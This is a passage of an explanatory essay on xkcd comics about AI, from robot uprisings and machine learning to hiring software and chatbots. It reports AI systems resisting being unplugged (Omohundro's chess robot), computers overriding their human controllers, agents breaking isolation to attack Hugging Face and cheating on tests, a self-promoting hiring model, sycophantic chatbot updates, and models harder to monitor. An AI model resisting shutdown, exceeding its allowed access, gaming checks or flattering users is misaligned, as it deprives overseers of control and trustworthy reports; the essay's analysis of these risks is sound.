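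Leaving out the law about self-protection may not be enough to avoid row 5, though SelfAwarePatterns wonders whether robots should have that law at all. Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) quotes the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who imagined a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The robot can't win once someone has unplugged it, so even without a law about protecting itself, it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, and to permanently stop anyone who keeps trying. Almost any goal would give a robot the same reason, provided the robot is capable enough to work it out and nothing else in its goals outweighs it.

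### Computers that disarm us

Munroe returned to the missiles in #1626, "Judgment Day" (2016). The title is the *Terminator* films' name for the day when Skynet, a military computer system, becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. In Munroe's version, the newly sentient computers that control our missiles fire them into the sun. According to the title text, this took a lot of booster rockets, but Amazon had recently built thousands to bring same-day delivery to its customers on the Moon.

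The missiles need the boosters to reach the sun. In *xkcd Judgment Day*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, readers complained that it would take less energy to throw the missiles out of the solar system. Earth moves around the sun at about 108,000 kilometres per hour, and so does anything launched from it. A missile has to lose nearly all of that speed to fall into the sun, but it can escape the solar system by increasing its speed by less than half.

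Another reader joked that the robots were lying about where they had sent the missiles. The humans in the strip would have trouble checking, like the people with the keys in "Robot Apocalypse", who know only what the computers tell them. The two stories have almost the same premise, but their machines want different things. Becoming sentient doesn't determine what a machine wants, so the strip is no evidence that sentient computers would be kind. Like #1450, whose AI only wants to get back in its box, it makes fun of the assumption that they would be murderous.

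The ending is also less comfortable than it looks, because people have lost control of the computers, even though the result is good. The computers act against the wishes of the people responsible for them on a matter of national survival, and no one can overrule them.

### "Robot Future"

Two strips about real robots, one military and one commercial, lead up to Munroe's clearest statement on AI danger. The earlier strip, #652, "More Accurate" (2009), is another *Terminator* parody. According to explain xkcd's *652*, Cueball bursts in with a shotgun to save a woman called Sarah from a robot assassin. He is still promising to fight for her when an explosion kills them both. The last panel shows the assassin, a Predator drone. The title text reads, "At some point there, we left the present and entered the future". People fly Predators by remote control, so someone was already controlling this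 robot assassin.

In February 2018, the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video in which one four-legged robot opens a door for another. As explain xkcd's *1955* points out, this undercut Munroe's old joke about robots and doors, though a commenter noted that the door had a lever, which is easier to open than a knob. In #1955, Cueball watches the video and decides that "we're definitely all gonna die". Megan replies that the robots should expect to die, since humans who see a robot open a door assume they are in mortal danger. The title text on xkcd's *Robots* drops the joke and advises readers to "be nervous about the people with the resources to build them."

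A month later, Munroe devoted a whole strip to the same idea. xkcd's *Robot Future* (2018), #1968, is a timeline with no characters. It runs from "Now" through two later events to three question marks. In the first event, AI becomes able to control "unstoppable swarms of killer robots". In the second, AI becomes self-aware and rebels against human control. A bracket labelled "The part I'm worried about" covers the time between the two events, and another, labelled "The part lots of people seem to worry about", covers everything after the rebellion. The title text begins with the point from #652, that flying robots already kill people, and ends, "I worry about who the machines give power to."

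The explain xkcd wiki's page on #1968 mentions Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had both signed an open letter about AI in 2015. Hawking had died two days before the strip came out, which the wiki's editors treat as a coincidence. They also think Munroe trusts sentient AI more than he trusts other people. "Judgment Day" might suggest this, but #1968 does not. The strip shows which period worries him, and its question marks leave open what a rebellious AI would do.

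No character speaks in #1968, so the "I" is probably Munroe. He does not seem to have discussed the dangers of AI in an interview, and AI safety researchers do not seem to have published a response to the strip. The host opened TED's *Randall Munroe answers your wildest questions* (2022) by wondering where the AI revolution would take us, but Munroe talked about geysers, paint and phones made of vacuum tubes. When the Union of Concerned Scientists (2024) asked what excited him about the future, he named planets around other stars and then geology.

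### Is the first bracket the one to worry about?

Munroe is right that fully obedient machines can be dangerous. A ruler who wants to turn weapons on the population has always needed soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse. Munroe's own nuclear scenario relies on some people ignoring the order. A swarm of robots that always obeys removes that protection, and one fan, commenting on #1955, argued that such a swarm would make rebellion nearly impossible.

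The same worry extends beyond weapons. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI risk, says the first owner of a superhuman AI could beat the stock markets, file more patents than anyone else and flood the web with persuasive articles. The owner would end up with huge power, in Tegmark's words, "without anyone voting for me".

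Recent diplomacy has not addressed which humans should control military AI. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and China's account of the talks said that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. Either commitment would rule out the rebellion on Munroe's timeline, but a dictator who personally directs a swarm of killer robots would comply with both.

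The timeline is harder to defend. Munroe puts loss of control last and makes it depend on self-awareness, but Omohundro's chess robot needs only a goal and some skill at pursuing it. A small loss of control also happened in July 2026, before anyone had an unstoppable robot swarm.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for the evaluator METR, describes a test of hacking skills in which OpenAI ran a large number of AI agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face. Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to pass. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, even though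 they recognized that this was outside their assigned tasks.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they call "often-unreliable", so the agents' motives are less certain than the attack itself. The agents were trying to pass a test, which is a long way from rebelling against humanity, and they did not need to be self-aware or want to be free. Nobody ordered the attack, so it was not misuse, and the machines did not give anybody power by carrying it out.

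Even if Munroe is right about which danger comes first, the later one may still need attention first, because learning how to prevent it may take many years. The power of the machines also matters, though his title text sets it aside, because it determines how much power their owner gets. The two dangers can also arise together. Tegmark warns that very smart machines will do exactly what people tell them, "literally", so a tyrant might give a swarm an order and get a result that neither he nor anyone else expected.

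Choosing between Munroe's brackets is difficult because protecting against one danger can increase the other. The table for #1613 shows the problem. A robot that puts obedience first will not rebel, but it will do whatever a tyrant asks. One that puts human safety first can refuse the tyrant, but it has to decide for itself what counts as harm, so everyone depends on its judgment. The computers in "Judgment Day" judged well, at least in the view of people who oppose nuclear weapons, but no one could have stopped them if they had judged badly.

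## Comics on machine learning, chatbots and software that makes decisions

Most of the machines in xkcd are unarmed and do jobs like sorting job applicants, finishing people's text messages or looking for stop signs. They cause trouble when someone relies on them without knowing how they reach their answers. Munroe drew that situation in *Machine Learning* (#1838, 17 May 2017).

### The pile of linear algebra

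In xkcd 1838, a stick figure with a paddle stands on a heap and explains to a visitor how it works. Data goes in through a funnel, passes through "this big pile of linear algebra" and ends up as answers in a box. When the visitor asks what happens if the answers are wrong, the figure replies, "Just stir the pile until they start looking right." The explain xkcd page *1838* compares the heap to compost, which gardeners also stir and keep damp.

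Language Log's *Machine learning* called the strip "slightly unfair, but funny" on the day it came out. The part about linear algebra is fair, because a neural network turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, and each of its layers multiplies the list it receives by a matrix, which is a grid of numbers called weights. In full, a layer computes f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W is the matrix, b is a list of constants and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero.

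Munroe's pile of linear algebra leaves out the nonlinear function f, which a real network needs between its layers. Multiplying by one matrix and then another gives the same result as multiplying once by a third, so without f a hundred layers could do no more than one. A fan on the wiki made much the same correction.

The comparison to stirring is unfair because a paddle moves compost around at random, while training changes a model's weights in a direction that reduces its error. Take a model with a single weight, w, which multiplies its input by w. The input is 2, the right answer is 10, and w starts at 3, so the model answers 6 and its squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error as 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising w will lower the error. The training program raises w by a small fraction of the slope's size, say 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. The new weight, 3.8, gives an answer of 7.6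 and a squared error of 5.76. Training a large model repeats this step many thousands of times, adjusting billions of weights at once.

"Until they start looking right" is also fair. Training scores only the answers, so a network that gets them right for a bad reason keeps its weights. Engineers check for this by testing the network on examples it has not seen, but a bad reason can produce right answers on those too. One fan imagined managers training a program to choose whom to promote, and correcting it whenever it disagreed with them, until it had picked up their prejudices. This seems a good description of the man with the paddle, who also keeps making changes until the answers look right, though another fan thought it had nothing to do with the strip.

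According to the title text, the pile is "technically recurrent" because it gets mushy over time. A recurrent network feeds its earlier results back into itself, which gives it a kind of memory, and in May 2017 most language software worked that way. The joke dated quickly, because less than four weeks later researchers at Google published the transformer, a design without recurrence that nearly all of today's chatbots are based on.

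People in the field took the strip well. A student interviewed for Dartmouth's *This is Your Machine Learning System?*, a page in a folklore collection, had found it on a Facebook page of computing memes and sent it to classmates. The student said that outsiders think machine learning is magic, but up close it really is sort of "a pile of algebra". According to a comment on the wiki, the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter reposted the strip in February 2024, when ChatGPT began answering people in gibberish. The strip didn't quite fit that case, because OpenAI traced the gibberish to a bug in the software that ran the model, which made some of the arithmetic come out wrong, and not to the model's training.

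### How far researchers can see into the pile

In 2017, a fan explained that neural networks are hard to understand because so much goes on inside them that it is "too much effort to do more than analyse outputs". Researchers have since studied what happens inside them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) built a more readable substitute for parts of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using units that mostly match recognisable ideas, and traced which ideas led to which. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, units for Texas became active on the way to "Austin". When the researchers swapped in the units for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

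They also found that the model adds two-digit numbers in an odd way, with one pathway estimating the total and another working out the last digit exactly. When asked how it had done the sum, the model gave the plausible but wrong explanation that it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were short.

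An easier way to follow a model is to read the reasoning that many newer models write out before they answer, but this is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI (December 2026), reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that no other method can yet fully replace reading it. Researchers can now look at parts of the pile, which nobody in Munroe's strip tries to do, but they still cannot check most of its output.

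### "AI Hiring Algorithm"

In #2237, from December 2019, a company examines how its hiring program, DeepAIHire, makes decisions. Ponytail presents the analysis and says that it "has raised some concerns". Her slide lists the program's "inferred internal weightings", which the wiki Explain xkcd transcribes on its page *2237*.

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Educational background | 0.0096 |
| Past experience | 0.0520 |
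| Recommendations | 0.0208 |
| Interview performance | 0.0105 |
| Enthusiasm for developing and expanding the use of the DeepAIHire algorithm | 783.5629 |

The last weight is more than 8,000 times the other four put together. In the title text on xkcd's *AI Hiring Algorithm*, the speaker is glad that Kate in R&D pushed for using another program, AlgoMaxAnalyzer, to look into this. The speaker begins to add that hiring her was a great decision, then stops at "waaaait". Fans disagree about what the speaker has realised. Some suspect that the two programs are allies or rivals. One fan proposed a simpler reading, that DeepAIHire hired Kate because she likes algorithms, which then led her to expose it.

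Fans also compared DeepAIHire to Roko's basilisk and to the AI that turns everything into paperclips, but the program could spread without planning or wanting to. Suppose it learns from managers' ratings of past employees, and the managers who chose the software rate its enthusiasts more highly. Enthusiasm for DeepAIHire would then predict high ratings, and each round of hiring would add more enthusiasts to the data.

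A real résumé-screening tool used stranger criteria, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins (2023). It treated being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school as the best predictors of job performance. The account is secondhand, but this kind of error is common. If a few of a company's best employees happen to share a name, nothing in the training data shows that the name is irrelevant.

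The joke became more realistic when companies began screening applicants with language models. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who had used the employer's model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own. This is a milder fault than DeepAIHire's, since the model favours its own style of writing rather than people who will promote it. But applicants who notice have a reason to use the employer's model, which would bring its maker more business without anyone intending it.

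Munroe is optimistic in imagining that anyone would find out what the program was doing. Kate could analyse it because she worked for the company that used it, but applicants and most researchers don't have that access. Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist who studies hiring software, told Communications of the ACM that vendors treat their models as intellectual property and have no obligation to release data on whether their assessments work. ZipRecruiter, one of the largest vendors, declined to tell the magazine how its screening works.

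### Leaks, prescriptions and stop signs

In #2169, "Predictive Models" (2019), someone types "Long live the revolution. Our next meeting will be at" into a phone, and the predictive text suggests the place and time. According to the caption, a model trained on what users type can leak it. In the title text, the revolutionaries learn from the same feature that the authorities plan to arrest them.

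A model can reveal private text from its training data, and the risk is greatest for unusual sentences. Millions of people have typed "see you at", so the model has many possible endings and none reveals much. Only the revolutionaries have typed the sentence in the strip, so the most likely ending is the one they typed. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generate a large amount of text, then searched it for passages copied from the training data. They confirmed more than 600, some containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. The model had memorised some of the passages from a single document. Developers can limit how much any one person's text affects the weights, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

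#1619, "Watson Medical Algorithm" (2015), is a mock flowchart of how IBM's Watson, the *Jeopardy!* winner that the company was then promoting to hospitals, diagnoses and treats patients. The title text admits to a minor glitch. The step "discharge patient" does not end the procedure, but leads back to "hunt down and capture patient". The target is a company selling a quiz champion as a doctor, and the suspicion was reasonable. In 2018, the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described cancer treatments recommended by Watson as "unsafe and incorrect".

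An AI in Utah now issues prescriptions, under much tighter limits than Munroe's flowchart. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a Nolla Health program that can prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit. It chooses from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so it can't do most of the harm a doctor could. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

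Those checks will catch common mistakes but could miss rare ones. If the physicians find no serious error in 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about six in a thousand. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would not be for most drugs, and a state that wanted to extend the scheme to them would need far more than 500 cases.

#1897, "Self Driving" (2017), shows a captcha, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The user has to say whether a picture contains a stop sign, and to answer quickly because "our self-driving car is almost at the intersection". In the caption, Munroe complains that much of what people call AI consists of ways to "offload work onto random strangers". The joke is mainly about the companies that sell AI, which do rely on human labour, though rarely while a car is already on the road. Google has said that it uses captcha answers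 to label images and build training data. Waymo's driverless taxis can send questions to paid remote staff when a road situation is unclear, but the car keeps control of the steering.

In #1958, "Self-Driving Issues" (2018), a character worries that someone could paint false lines on a road or drop a cardboard pedestrian in front of a driverless car. Then he realises that both tricks would work on human drivers, and asks what is stopping people now. The characters conclude that most people aren't murderers, which one of them calls an underappreciated part of the road safety system.

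This is a good correction to a common assumption in security, that attackers will do anything they could do. So far Munroe has mostly been right. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that a traffic cone on the hood immobilised a driverless taxi, and they used the trick to block traffic, not to kill anyone.

The comparison with human drivers is weaker because some tricks work only on machines. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov, Fernandes and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their image classifier misidentified the sign in 84.8% of the frames, usually as a speed limit sign. A person would have seen a stop sign with stickers on it. The researchers attacked a classifier they had trained themselves, and a real car also has maps and other sensors. Still, thousands of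 cars may run the same software, so one murderer who finds a flaw in it can attack all of them, whereas a cardboard pedestrian threatens one stretch of road. Munroe's title text says that if most people suddenly become murderers, "we'll need to push out a firmware update or something", but with shared software a single murderer might be enough to make an update necessary.

### "Constructive" and what the filter measures

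The strip most relevant to alignment may be "Constructive" (#810, 2010), though it never mentions danger. Spammers have learned to beat captchas, so a character has designed a new test for joining a website. Applicants rate other people's comments as constructive or not, then write comments for others to rate. A friend asks what will happen when spammers build bots that make helpful, constructive comments. The designer replies, "Mission. Fucking. Accomplished."

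The comic is an argument as well as a joke. Spammers will do whatever gets them past the filter, so if only constructive comments get past, they will have to produce constructive comments, which is what the website wanted in the first place. The website no longer needs to tell people from bots or care about the spammers' motives. The title text applies the same reasoning to humans. Its speaker starts to worry about people who can't join because they are terrible at making helpful comments, then breaks off with "oh".

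Companies now train chatbots in a similar way. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The resulting bots write helpful comments, often better than people's, so Munroe's designer was largely right.

But the filter measures whether raters like a comment, which is a little different from whether it helps them. OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the update flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which had probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

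Munroe addressed this problem in #2899, "Goodhart's Law" (2024). The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A character who hears this proposes a bonus for anyone who identifies a measure that has become a target, which would create a new target.

The designer also assumes that a bot helpful enough to join will stay helpful. His test applies only when a user joins, so a patient spammer could have a bot write good comments until it is admitted and then use it to sell watches. Rating every comment would address this, but it would not stop false comments that the raters can't recognize as false.

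A bot may also get past the filter without writing any constructive comments. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan (December 2026) measures similar behavior by recording how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%.

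NIST, the US standards institute, found agents that cheated by solving a task with information the test was not meant to give them. AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It did not prompt any model to cheat. AISI uses another AI to review the records of each run, and because that monitor misses some cases, it treats its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds.

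The wide range in Gray Swan's results matters more for Munroe's argument than any single figure. All these models come from companies that want them to do well on tests, yet some nearly always do the work while others more often cheat. Google made models of both kinds. Training a machine to pass tests therefore does not inevitably make it cheat, but a pass does not prove that it did the work honestly. Even an agent that cheated on only 0.8% of everyday tasks would do so about eight times in every thousand, and its employer would have to identify those cases.

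### Two jokes about minds

#329, "Turing Test" (2007), proposes extra credit for a machine that convinces the examiner that *he* is the computer. The examiner, shaken, admits that the machine makes some good points. Something like this has happened, though to the examiner's other guest. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once and then say which was which. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they took the real human for the computer in nearly three conversations out of four.

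In #505, "A Bunch of Rocks" (2008), a man stranded forever in an endless desert lays out rows of stones, working out each row from the one above by a fixed rule. The rows form a computer, which he uses to simulate a universe, apparently ours. He apologises to readers that if they see a speck of dust vanish, he must have misplaced a rock. The mathematics is sound, since Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that a very simple rule of this kind, Rule 110, can carry out any computation given enough space and time. The material of a computer therefore makes no difference to what it can calculate. Whether the people in the simulation would feel anything is a separate question. The comic's premise is that they would, since its readers are among them.

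### The chatbot era

Munroe has drawn very little about large language models since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. No title in xkcd's list from the following three years mentions a chatbot or a language model, although titles often don't reveal a strip's subject. Of 29 strips from January to June 2026, about half of those he published in that time, none mentions AI in its title or title text (xkcd, 2026). Their subjects include epoxy, board games, the aurora and the moons of Jupiter.

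The clear exception is #3126, "Disclaimer", from August 2025. Its title text is a reply to someone who doubts that any human would answer a forum thread about Tom Bombadil, a minor character in *The Lord of the Rings*, with hundreds of words of carefully formatted text and "two separate uses of the word 'delve'", a word many readers treat as a sign of ChatGPT. The speaker says, "Unfortunately for both of us, you are wrong." The joke is on the suspicious reader and on people who write at length about Tom Bombadil, not on the technology or its sellers.

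Some fans recognised themselves in the comic. One, in the Straight Dope message board's *xkcd thread*, has always used a lot of em-dashes and was disappointed that ChatGPT was "sort of ruining them". Under *xkcd #3126*, a post on the forum feddit.it, another reader predicted that someone would soon paste in a chatbot's answer that included the words "Not ChatGPT output. I'm just like this." Once chatbots start adding such a disclaimer, it no longer shows that a person wrote the text.
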